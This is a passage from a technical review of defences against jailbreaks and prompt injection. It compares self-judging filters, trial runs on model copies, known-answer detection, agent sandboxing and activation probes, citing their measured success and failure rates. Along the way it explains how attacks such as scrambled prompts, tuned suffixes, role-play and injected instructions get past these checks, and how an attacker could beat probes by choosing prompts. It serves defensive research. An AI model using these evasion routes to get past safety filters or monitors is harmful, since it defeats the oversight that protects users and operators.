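The third row is the most relevant to a filter built from a copy, because it shows how Llama-3-8B judged prompts that had jailbroken it. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 99.3% to just under 100%, but the calculation assumes the prompts are independent, and many are variants of one request.

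The grader that decided which prompts counted as jailbreaks was also Llama-3-8B. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed its decisions and found them reasonable, but at least one is doubtful. One of the two prompts that got past the filter asked where to find dealers in stolen car parts in Johannesburg, and the answer it graded as harmful recommended the city's Chamber of Commerce. When the evaluator read the 1,000 answers instead of the prompts, it flagged only 760. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it was more lenient than the grader. If the evaluator was right about some of the other 240, then some of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks were not.

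Best-of-N is also an easy attack for a judge to spot. Scrambled letters and random capitals leave the harmful request readable and look suspicious in themselves. Llama missed two of the 159 unaltered requests, a higher rate than on any of the scrambled sets. Armstrong and colleagues argue that an attacker's aims conflict, because a prompt has to be clear enough for the deployed model to follow and obscure enough for the evaluator to miss. Claude's errors fit this argument, since five of its six misses on the two sorted sets were prompts that had failed to jailbreak Llama. Four of those five had drawn one "yes" in five, so giving "yes" more weight would have caught them. The argument is weaker for disguises that a model can read easily, such as role-play. The tests did not include such disguises, or text addressed to the evaluator, the weakness that readers had exploited in 2022.

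There is very little evidence on over-blocking. Llama blocked one of 250 normal prompts, a question about meeting women nearby, and Claude blocked none. With so few prompts, the true rates could be as high as 2.2% and 1.5%. The result counts against the complaint that the screener is merely strict, since it stopped nearly every attack while blocking at most one normal prompt in 250. But ordinary questions are easy to distinguish from scrambled demands for weapons, and the test had no set of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks.

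Claude was as good as Llama at catching the prompts that had jailbroken Llama, so these results give no evidence that a judge works better when it is a copy of the model it protects.

### Checking while the model answers

Twenty-five rounds of step-by-step reasoning delay the answer, especially if the queries run one after another. SelfDefend reduces the delay by checking the prompt and generating the answer at the same time. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) proposed the idea and tested it by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it in full. The design is called a shadow stack, a term from computer security, where a program keeps a protected second record of its return addresses to detect tampering.

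The system sends each prompt to both copies. The deployed model starts to answer, but the system holds the text back. The checking copy receives the prompt wrapped in one of two sets of instructions. In the direct version, it has to quote any part that might break its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak, and otherwise say "No". In the intent version, which includes two worked examples, it has to summarise the true purpose of the request in a sentence and then judge the summary. The system releases the answer if the checking copy says "No", and otherwise refuses and names the offending part. This saves no computation on blocked prompts, as a filter that runs first would, but the check usually finishes before the answer does. In three of the four configurations, over 95% of normal prompts had no extra delay.

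Wang and colleagues tested January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against ten kinds of attack, using the same model in both roles. The attacks included hand-written role-play, automated search, requests broken into innocent-looking pieces, and harmful questions in Bengali. The table averages their results over all ten.

| Model and question | Attacks that work with no filter | Attacks the copy passes | Attacks that work with the filter | Normal prompts answered, without → with filter |
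|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 65.5% | 88.3% | 59.8% | 97.7% → 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 65.5% | 32.3% | 23.6% | 97.7% → 97.2% |
| GPT-4, direct | 31.5% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 97.3% → 94.6% |
| GPT-4, intent | 31.5% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 97.3% → 97.0% |

GPT-4 was much better at judging attacks than at refusing them, but GPT-3.5 with the direct question was worse at judging them. As a judge, it let through 98% of the hand-written role-play prompts, though it had answered only 26% of them as a chatbot. With the intent question, it let through 1.5%. GPT-4, by contrast, did better with the direct question. Wang and colleagues think the direct question relies on the model's own ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts, while the intent question leads a weaker model through the reasoning. The worked examples, which only the intent version had, may also have helped.

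The gap between judging and refusing depends on how Wang and colleagues counted successful attacks. For nine of the ten attacks, they counted any response without a refusal phrase. For the Bengali questions, they had GPT-4 assess the answers instead, and the gap reversed. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of these questions, but its checking copy let through 14.2% with the direct wording and 30.4% with the intent wording. Some of the safe answers may have come from poor Bengali rather than caution.

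Wang and colleagues themselves recommend checking prompts with a cheaper dedicated model rather than a second instance of the deployed one, and they trained such a model on GPT-4's verdicts.

An outside test gave less encouraging results. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, ran SelfDefend on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and had GPT-4o judge whether the final answers were harmful. Averaged over nine sets of attacks, the success rate fell from 23.7% to 14.5% with the direct question and to 8.7% with the intent question. The intent question cut the success rate of prompts found by random search from 83% to 4%, but that of hand-written role-play prompts only from 42.8% to 37.4%. The filter refused 5.3% of ordinary instructions with the intent question and 6.5% with the direct question. That is more than twice the share of the same instructions that GPT-4 lost to refusals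 in the original study, although the two studies measured refusals differently.

Yin and colleagues add a second test to the model's verdict on the original prompt. One call to the model turns the request into a structured outline, another rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If a disguise has scattered harmful content across the prompt, some of that content tends to be lost in these steps, and the filter treats the mismatch as a sign of concealment. Together, the two tests cut average attack success to 3.3% and refused 1.9% of harmless requests. Role-play prompts, which read as coherent text and produce little mismatch, still succeeded 24.9% of the time.

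### Harmful requests and strange text

A judge may block an attack for the wrong reason. This is visible in a simpler filter that Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. In their input-only design, an evaluator is queried once about the user's prompt and replies with one word, safe or unsafe, without any reasoning. If the answer is safe, the prompt goes to the model that responds to the user, which they call the generator.

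The attack adds a suffix, a string of odd-looking text that an automated search has tuned to make the generator comply. Brown and colleagues added such suffixes to 100 harmful instructions. With no filter, the attack worked for 95% of the instructions on Vicuna-7B, 89% on Mistral-7B and 45% on Llama 2, all models from 2023. They tested four general-purpose models as evaluators: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and GPT-4. No attack succeeded in eleven of the twelve generator-evaluator pairings, including those where Vicuna and Llama 2 each served as its own evaluator. In the twelfth, where GPT-4 checked prompts for Mistral, 1% succeeded. The search tuned these suffixes against only the generator. An attacker who tunes one against both models succeeds considerably more often.

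The results for harmless prompts are more complicated. Brown and colleagues gave each evaluator 100 safe instructions, on subjects such as coffee and ukulele chords, in three forms.

| Evaluator | Harmless request alone | With an untuned suffix | With an attack suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

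The untuned suffix was the string of exclamation marks from which the automated search starts. It led Vicuna to label 91 of 100 harmless requests unsafe. Vicuna's perfect record against the attacks is therefore weak evidence that it detected the harm, since it would have blocked nearly any prompt ending in a string of punctuation. All four evaluators caught the harmful instructions when no suffix was attached, so they can recognise a plainly worded harmful request. But the attack prompts contained both a harmful instruction and a suffix, and the test cannot show which one led the evaluators to answer "unsafe".

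Brown and colleagues are unsure what an evaluator should do with a harmless request that carries an attack suffix. The text is clearly an attempt at manipulation, and the same suffix would do damage on a different request. But the deployed model would give a harmless answer, so an evaluator that accurately estimated the model's susceptibility would let the request through. Blocking suffixes of this kind does little harm, because hardly any real user types them by accident. But source code, other languages and pasted data also look strange, and an evaluator that reacts to strangeness could block legitimate prompts that contain them.

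### Why a model can recognise what it fails to refuse

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of the gap between judging a prompt harmful and refusing it. They took 500 prompts from an attack that rewrites a harmful request and hides it inside another task, such as completing a table. They gave each prompt to five open models from 2024, once to classify and once to answer. Because they recorded both results for every prompt, their figures also show what a checking copy would have caught.

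| Model | Recognised as harmful | Answered safely | Recognised but answered unsafely | Neither recognised nor answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% of the attacks and resisted 8%. The last column gives the share of attacks that would have succeeded despite a filter made from a copy of the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B this is 13.8%, down from about 92% with no filter. In the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was the better judge but was not reliably better at refusing. Llama-3.1-70B resisted fewer attacks than the 8-billion-parameter version.

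Ding and colleagues chose this attack partly for its high success rate, so some of the gap comes from that choice. All 500 prompts were harmful, so a model that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%.

One explanation for the gap is that the model attends to different words when it assesses a prompt than when it follows the prompt as instructions. Ding and colleagues deleted words from jailbreak prompts one at a time, measured how much each deletion changed the output, and checked how far the 15 most influential words overlapped with the original harmful request. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the overlap was 0.16 when the model answered and 0.33 when it judged. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. In one example, words like "create" and "summarize" influenced the answer most, while words like "stealing" and "hacking" had the most influence on the verdict.

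The models' activations changed in a similar way. In all three of these models, ordinary harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, and jailbreak wording moved harmful requests toward the harmless group. Adding an instruction to judge the prompt's safety moved these requests back. This is suggestive, but Ding and colleagues measured the activations at the last token of the final layer, where they largely reflect the word the model is about to produce. A prompt's activations may therefore fall near the harmful group just because the model is about to write "I cannot."

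Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions suggests a more specific explanation, that the judge relies on a harmfulness signal the attack has left intact. *JBShield* (2025) builds a detector on the related observation that jailbreak prompts activate both a "toxic" concept and a separate "jailbreak" concept inside the model. If the judge relies on the harmfulness signal, it should fail when the disguise hides the harm itself, as Chua and colleagues found for requests written as code. SelfDefend's results on Qwen2.5-72B are consistent with this, since the filter stopped only half of the successful code attacks.

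The search that produced Brown and colleagues' suffixes rewarded text for making the generator comply but not for making an evaluator answer "safe", so there was little reason for the suffixes to have the second effect. Part of the gap in static tests may exist only because attackers had not yet tried to close it.

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) point out in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* that once a chatbot has started its reply by agreeing to help, the most likely continuation is that help. A judge doesn't start with such an agreement, because it is given the whole text and only has to output a label.

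A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Ding and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, uses a single instance and tells it to analyse the request and refuse if it finds anything harmful. This reduced Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate to zero on the two hardest attacks they tested. When they kept the analysis but removed the instruction about what to do next, the rate rose to 87%. That figure counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and many of these were probably mild, since GPT-4o rated the responses only 2.05 on average on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Still, the model often failed to act on its analysis without the instruction. A filter with a separate copy avoids this problem because software acts on the copy's verdict.

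### Evidence that self-classification is weak

Zhang and colleagues found that models are poor at judging whether text is harmful. They attribute this to safety training, in which models see harmful requests followed by refusals but rarely have to label text as harmful or harmless. A classification question therefore differs from the format in which the model learned to be careful.

Their alternative, PARDEN, asks the model to repeat its own answer. A safety-trained model will copy out a harmless text but tends to refuse to copy a harmful one. The filter compares the original answer y with the attempted repetition using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. It blocks the answer if

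BLEU(y, repetition of y) < t

Harmless answers scored 0.95 on average and harmful ones 0.44, so a threshold between them separates most cases.

To compare this fairly with a yes-or-no verdict, Zhang and colleagues turned the verdict into a score as well, by subtracting the model's raw score for "No" as its next word from its score for "Yes". They then set the threshold so that the classifier caught 90% of harmful answers. With Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the classifier wrongly flagged 24.8% of harmless answers, while repetition flagged 2.0%. Llama 2's plain verdicts were therefore poor when compared at a fixed detection rate, a comparison the commenters of 2022 lacked.

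This may count less against a verdict filter that reads prompts. PARDEN and its rival both judged answers, and models seem to judge answers less accurately than prompts. Brown and colleagues' evaluators let through at most 1% of attacks when they read the input, and up to 15% when they read only the output. DATDP caught 998 of 1,000 prompts and 760 of the answers to them. Llama 2 made no mistakes on Brown and colleagues' plain requests, harmful or harmless, so it probably flags less than a quarter of ordinary harmless inputs.

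The explanation from training is plausible but unproven, since repetition may have beaten classification for other reasons. PARDEN's prompt contains worked examples. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, its overall score for separating harmful from harmless answers, where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.955 to 0.941 with full-length repetition, still above the classifier's 0.922. Llama 2's classifier also did far better on a set of insults and threats, wrongly flagging only 1.8% of harmless answers at the same detection rate. If the question format were the only problem, the classifier should have done badly on that set too.

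Other results do support the worry about false alarms. Ding and colleagues tested a defence that asks a model, in one line, whether its answer describes harmful behaviour. The defence lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 50%, and GPT-4o's from 90% to 74%, apparently because the models mistook harmless material for harmful. GPT-3.5 made the opposite error with SelfDefend's direct question, letting through attacks that it would have refused to answer.

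Larger and newer models are better judges, but a high score on one kind of attack does not guarantee a high score on another. Qwen2.5-72B recognised all 500 of Ding and colleagues' jailbreaks. In Yin and colleagues' test of SelfDefend, the same model served as the checking copy and stopped only about one in eight of the role-play prompts that worked.

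## A trial run on a disposable copy

A verdict filter fails when the copy misjudges an input. In a trial run, the copy does not have to judge anything. The filter sends the input to a model whose answers no user will see, collects one or more answers, and has a judge label each one safe or unsafe. If the trial model is an exact copy of the deployed model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, the share of unsafe answers is a direct estimate of susceptibility:

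ŝ(x) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_b) / b

Here b is the number of trial answers, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the judge labels answer i unsafe and 0 otherwise.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives a reason to judge answers instead of prompts. An attacker can revise a prompt until the model that reads it stops following its safety instructions, but a judge that sees only the answer never reads the attacker's arguments. The attacker can still ask for the answer in a form the judge does not recognise as harmful. Models also judged answers less accurately than prompts in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues.

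*Gradient Cuff* (2024) was an early detector based on the protected model's own behaviour. It measures how readily the model refuses an input, then how sharply this changes when the input changes slightly. On two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, it outperformed the existing defences against six kinds of attack.

Instead of running a trial on a full copy, an operator could let the deployed model answer and have the judge read that answer before the user does. This takes one run of the model instead of two, and the judge sees the text the user would receive rather than another sample from the same distribution. A trial is worth running if it uses a model that needs much less compute, draws several samples, or stops an agent from acting on an unchecked input.

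### Small models as stand-ins

Cai and colleagues use much smaller draft models, with 125 or 135 million parameters. Two of the three models they protect have at least 70 billion. The draft model generates b answers, and the guard classifier LlamaGuard 2 classifies each one together with the prompt. The filter blocks the input if the share of unsafe answers exceeds a threshold τ. In the main tests b is 20 and τ is 0.15, so the filter allows an input with three unsafe answers and blocks one with four.

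The design depends on transfer, meaning that a prompt built to jailbreak the large model also draws unsafe answers from the small one. To measure transfer, Cai and colleagues used three automated attacks to generate about 30,000 prompts from 50 harmful requests, aimed at three models from 2024: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply, AutoDAN evolves more readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a language model refine the request. They collected 4.23 million answers from six small models and had LlamaGuard 2 label them.

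GCG prompts transferred well to two of the small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, with rates as high as 0.88. AutoDAN's highest rate was 0.53, and most were below 0.2. Cai and colleagues conclude that AutoDAN tailors its prompts more closely to the model under attack. That may be right, but their formula counts only prompts that jailbreak both models, so the rate also drops when a prompt fails on the large model. Transfer rates also varied by subject, often exceeding 0.6 for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and were generally lower for fraud, drugs and cyberbullying.

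A filter can work with a rate of 0.2 because attack prompts only have to draw unsafe drafts more often than harmless prompts do. In the study, harmless prompts almost never drew unsafe drafts, while the share of unsafe drafts for GCG prompts ranged from zero to one. As a hypothetical example, if each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe for an attack and a 0.5% chance for a harmless prompt, blocking prompts with four or more unsafe drafts out of 20 would stop 89% of the attacks and about three in a million harmless prompts. More drafts cannot help with an attack that never transfers, though, and some of the GCG prompts drew no unsafe drafts.

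Drafts from OPT-125M reduced the number of attacks LlamaGuard 2 missed by an average of 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, compared with having it read the prompt alone. The paper's headline figure, 32.4%, is the average of these two results. An operator who mainly faces readable attacks, such as AutoDAN, should expect a reduction closer to 7.7%.

| What the guard reads | Time to block an attack | Harmless prompts allowed |
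|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds | 98% |
| Prompt and 20 drafts | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds | 98% |
| Prompt and the deployed model's full answer | Up to 8.8 seconds for Phi-3, over 334 for Qwen1.5 | 98% to 99% |

The output guard, which has to wait for the full answer, took 101.6 seconds to block AutoDAN attacks on Llama-3-70B, while the filter with drafts took less than one second. On a harmless prompt, the deployed model still has to answer, but the drafts added only 0.59% to the total time. Cai and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor, and the added percentage would be larger for a service that answers faster.

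Drafts also reduced missed attacks by 17.4% on average compared with the output guard, although the results varied widely. This is surprising because the drafts come from a tiny model, while the output guard checks the answer the user would receive. Cai and colleagues suggest that several drafts give a stronger signal than one answer. The scoring may also have favored the drafts, because it counts every attack prompt that a guard allows as a miss, even if the deployed model refuses it and the output guard correctly passes the refusal.

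The 98% figure comes from ordinary writing, reasoning and general knowledge questions, with no harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. A perplexity filter allowed 88% of the same questions. The 98% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports 95% accuracy on harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.20. A higher threshold should block fewer harmless prompts, so accuracy at 0.15 should be no higher than 95%.

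These drafts probably do not measure susceptibility. In one of the paper's examples, an attack prompt asks for a program that posts hate speech. Llama-3-70B complies, while OPT-125M rambles about how often such a bot would try to kill someone. The guard labels both answers unsafe, but the second would not help an attacker. The filter also treats a refusal from the draft model as a sign of harm, so it would probably block plainly worded requests that the deployed model would refuse anyway. In practice, it works much like a verdict filter whose judge also reads the draft.

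### Repeated trials and weak jailbreaks

An exact copy would measure susceptibility, but only with sampling error. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose an input draws a harmful answer with probability q on each run, and the filter blocks it if any of b trial answers is harmful. Assume that the judge is perfect, the runs are independent and the attacker has unlimited attempts. The attack succeeds if all b trial answers are harmless and the deployed model's answer is harmful, which has probability

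P(q) = q(1 − q)^b

The derivative is (1 − q)^(b−1) × [1 − (b + 1)q], so P is largest at q = 1/(b + 1). For b = 20, the attacker's best input works about 4.8% of the time.

| Chance of a harmful answer per run (q) | Chance of passing 20 trials | Chance of passing and then working | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 2.1 million |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.23% | 434 |
| 4.8% | 37.7% | 1.8% | 56 |
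| 1% | 81.8% | 0.82% | 122 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.10% | 1,020 |

The filter makes strong jailbreaks useless but does much less against weak ones. The 4.8% input would need 21 attempts on average without the filter and needs 56 with it, which is less than three times as many. Doubling b to 40 raises the minimum average from 56 attempts to 110, but the operator must then generate 40 trial answers for every input from every user. Limiting attempts takes less computation. An attacker using the 4.8% input would trigger about 35 blocks before the first success, enough for an operator to notice and suspend the account.

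Real judges make mistakes in both directions. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers unsafe, a filter that blocks an input when any of 20 answers is judged unsafe would stop 18% of harmless inputs. Requiring four such judgments, as Cai and colleagues do, cuts this to fewer than one in 20,000. But with an exact copy, it would also raise the attacker's best chance to about 9.7% per attempt, or roughly one success in ten attempts.

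If the judge misses a share m of harmful answers at random, the peak of P rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m), from 1.8% to 2.2% for m = 20%. Repeated trials can then beat an output filter, which judges only the deployed model's actual answer. If an input works 80% of the time and the judge misses 20% of harmful answers, 16% of attempts would get a harmful answer past the output filter, whereas 20 trials would stop nearly all of them. With a perfect judge, the output filter would stop every attack and the trials would be pointless. Repetition also does not help if the judge always misses a particular kind of harmful answer.

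Cai and colleagues generate drafts by combining beam search with random sampling, so the assumption of independent runs fails. Beam search keeps the most probable continuations of a prompt, which tend to resemble one another, so 20 drafts contain less information than 20 separate runs. This may partly explain why the number of drafts made little difference in their tests. The exception was when a single unsafe draft was enough to block an input. More drafts then reduced missed attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

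### Known-answer detection

Another kind of trial needs no judge of harmful content. It comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model will process, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack as a change to the data that makes an application perform the attacker's task instead of its own. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to perform the task in the prompt and has to overcome the model's refusal. An injected task can be harmless in itself, such as printing the word "yes".

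In known-answer detection, the defender gives a model a trivial task with a known reply, typically to repeat a random string (the key) and ignore the text that follows. The suspect data comes next. If the reply does not contain the key, the data has probably interfered with the task. With g for the detection model, s for the instruction, k for the key and ‖ for joining two texts, the rule is:

x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

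The model's weakness for injected instructions thus becomes the means of detecting them.

Liu and colleagues tested the known-answer method on GPT-4 in 2023, with data from seven language tasks. Against an attack that combined several tricks, it missed 0% to 12% of contaminated texts, depending on the task. It wrongly flagged 7% of clean texts in hate speech detection and none in the other six tasks. A verdict prompt worded much like Gorman and Armstrong's 2022 proposal missed no attacks, but it flagged 15% to 93% of clean texts. Its worst results were on hate speech and spam detection, where clean texts can be offensive or fraudulent. The known-answer test did better on these tasks because unpleasant content does not stop a model from repeating a key.

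Some simpler attacks got past the test. When the application's task was to correct grammar, the test missed 86% of injections that began with a false statement that the task was complete. GPT-4 then carried out the injected task correctly on 88% of the texts that had passed. These injections overrode the instruction to correct grammar but not the instruction to repeat the key, so the test let them through even though it used the same model as the application.

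The same group tried to fix this with training. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, fine-tuned the detection model to be easier to hijack than an ordinary model. If ℓ(k, y) measures how far an output y is from the key, training chooses g to minimise

−(average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) over contaminated x) + β × (average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) over clean x)

The first term rewards the model for failing to repeat the key when the data contains an injection, the second rewards it for repeating the key when the data is clean, and β sets the balance between them. With Mistral-7B, from 2023, as the detector, the trained version had a false alarm rate of at most 1% and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. The untrained version had a false alarm rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks optimised by an automated search. Training deliberately makes the detector more susceptible to injections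 than the deployed model, so it is no longer a copy of that model.

Liu and colleagues also tested using the same model as both the detector and the deployed model. They used two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, and optimised the injected text to pass the test. Between 95% and 99% of the contaminated texts passed. Of these, only 4% to 5% made the deployed model perform the injected task, which is some support for using a copy as the detector. But the deployed model's score on its proper task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the other, so an input can do damage even when the injection fails.

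Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that an attacker who knows about it can exploit.

The method is hard to apply to chatbot jailbreaks. It assumes that the text being tested should contain no instructions, but nearly everything a chatbot user types is an instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may mistake a user's legitimate instructions for an attack.

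### Delay, missing history and unfinished answers

A known-answer trial is quick because the expected reply is only a few characters long. On the same hardware, the Mistral-7B detector took 1.6 seconds per query, while Llama-3-8B took 15.3 seconds to complete a task. A full copy that writes a whole answer takes about as long as the deployed model, so the user waits roughly twice as long even if all the trials run in parallel. Yin and colleagues avoid most of the wait as SelfDefend does, by running the check while the deployed model answers. A trial filter could do this too, but the operator would still pay for every run.

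Stopping the trial answer after a few sentences would save time and money, but an answer that opens with background and gives the dangerous details near the end could then pass. Chua and colleagues found that the model's internal signal of harm returned once the model had begun to answer, so the opening may be enough to catch some attacks. But they measured that signal in the model's activations, and a judge reading the same few words may see nothing wrong.

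A trial can also go wrong because the copy lacks the earlier conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, includes simulated attackers that may open with harmless questions to prepare for a later request. A copy that receives only the latest message may give a harmless answer where the deployed model, which has the whole conversation, would give a harmful one. Context can also prevent false alarms, which is why Liu and colleagues propose adding chat history to their detector. To reproduce the deployed model's situation, the filter has to give the copy the system prompt, the full conversation and any documents the user has supplied, so each trial takes more compute as the conversation grows.

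### Trials for agents

An agent acts through tools, so its trial run can do the harm that the filter is meant to prevent. If the copy actually deletes a file or sends an email, blocking the input afterwards does not undo the action.

A trial run can record which tools the agent tries to call. *MELON* (2025), a defence against prompt injection, runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral one that should need no tools, but keeps the data the tools have already returned. If the same calls appear in both runs, they probably come from instructions hidden in that data.

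A longer trial needs replies from the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for testing customer service agents. A language model answers each tool call with invented data that fits the tool's format and the earlier conversation. The agent never touches real records, but it may behave differently when the data is real.

Another option is to have a model predict what each action would do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four recent models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In digital workflows, checking every action against a prediction raised scores for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as safely completed rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models. The checks used about six times as many tokens in the workflows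 and three times as many in the household tasks. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions cannot explain all of the improvement.

Running an action in a sandbox gives better evidence than predicting its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system for agents that write code. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, runs the proposed command there, and records which files change, which credentials the command reads and which network connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. An approved command runs only once, so the model judges its actual effects. A weak jailbreak therefore cannot produce a harmless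 result in the trial and a harmful one afterwards, as it can with a chatbot's sampled answers.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, both from 2026. Of 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. In a second test, they hid destructive code inside tools that ordinary commands call. They paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command, so a filter that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% with the existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Judging a command's predicted effects instead of only its text reduced harm but not false alarms, while judging its observed effects reduced both.

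These tests involved users with legitimate requests, so they do not measure how well Caper would stop someone trying to jailbreak the agent. The method also works only for effects that the system can undo. Caper disables outbound network access during the trial because restoring a snapshot cannot bring back data that has left the machine. An agent that sends emails or makes payments therefore cannot have a full trial, so its operator has to rely on simulated tools or predictions for those actions.

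## Reading the likely outcome from the model's internal activations

A trial run has to generate at least part of an answer for every input. A probe makes its prediction earlier, from the activations the model produces while it processes the prompt. Most probes are very small classifiers. If h(x) is the vector of activations at one layer for the last token of the prompt, a linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

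The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by running the model on many prompts, labeling each prompt by how the model behaved, and fitting the probe to those labels. If the label is whether the model gave a harmful answer, p(x) estimates susceptibility. Many published probes use other labels, such as whether the request is harmful, so their scores don't estimate susceptibility.

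The deployed model has to process the prompt anyway, so an operator who has its weights can attach the probe to it and stop before the first word of the answer. The filter then needs no second copy of the model, and the activations already reflect the real system prompt and the whole conversation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both put probes at the front of their production filters by January 2026 because this takes so little extra compute.

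A filter with a probe also doesn't rely on a written answer. A copy asked for a forecast may describe what ought to happen instead of what would, and text in the prompt can manipulate its verdict. The probe's signal comes from the same network, but the probe has no instructions for an attacker to override. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compared activations with written reasoning as evidence, using models that reason in writing before they answer. A linear probe on the activations predicted whether the final answer would be safe much better than people, language models or classifiers that read the reasoning, which was sometimes misleading. That probe used activations from the reasoning, so its task was easier than an input filter's.

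### A probe that answers only when confident

Ashok and May trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers, using the output of the 18th layer at the last token of the prompt. For their refusal experiment they took malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, the dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They told the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with all others, then labelled each prompt by whether the model refused.

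A probe that always guesses will sometimes guess badly, so Ashok and May let theirs abstain. The probe gives a probability for "refuse" and one for "comply", and its confidence is the larger of the two. On a separate set of validation prompts, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold q that satisfies

(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

The system accepts the probe's prediction if its confidence is above q, and otherwise lets the model run. On WildJailbreak, the probe's confidence was above q for 83% of the test prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions matched what the model did. The conference version of the paper by Ashok and May reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%.

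The 83% figure is less relevant to jailbreak filters than it seems. The model was explicitly instructed to refuse malicious requests, so it should mostly have refused those and answered the others. A probe could therefore do well by detecting malice alone. A deployed chatbot usually relies on its safety training instead of such instructions, and the prompts that matter most for a jailbreak filter are the malicious ones the chatbot would answer.

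In the same study, fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than probes on smaller versions. Accuracy was slightly lower when the model's output was long, which could matter for jailbreaks because a harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal. Probes could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May think a probe can only use knowledge that the model has.

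### What the 90% depends on

The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses held-out examples to control a classifier's error rate. In its standard form, the classifier outputs a set of labels it considers plausible, and the theorem guarantees that

Pr[the true label is in the set] ≥ 1 − α

for an error rate α chosen in advance. This is an average over all inputs. Ashok and May's threshold controls something slightly different, the accuracy of the confident predictions alone, and it does so by matching past performance on the validation set. With plenty of validation data the result should be close to 90%, but the theorem doesn't promise it. When they predicted whether the model would produce correctly formatted output, agreement was as low as 84% on one dataset.

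The theorem also requires the validation prompts and the new prompts to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing which prompts to send. For example, they might try a thousand variants and keep one that the probe confidently misjudges. The probe's 90% record does not apply to that prompt, because it was not drawn from the validation distribution, and the attacker can send it again as often as they like.

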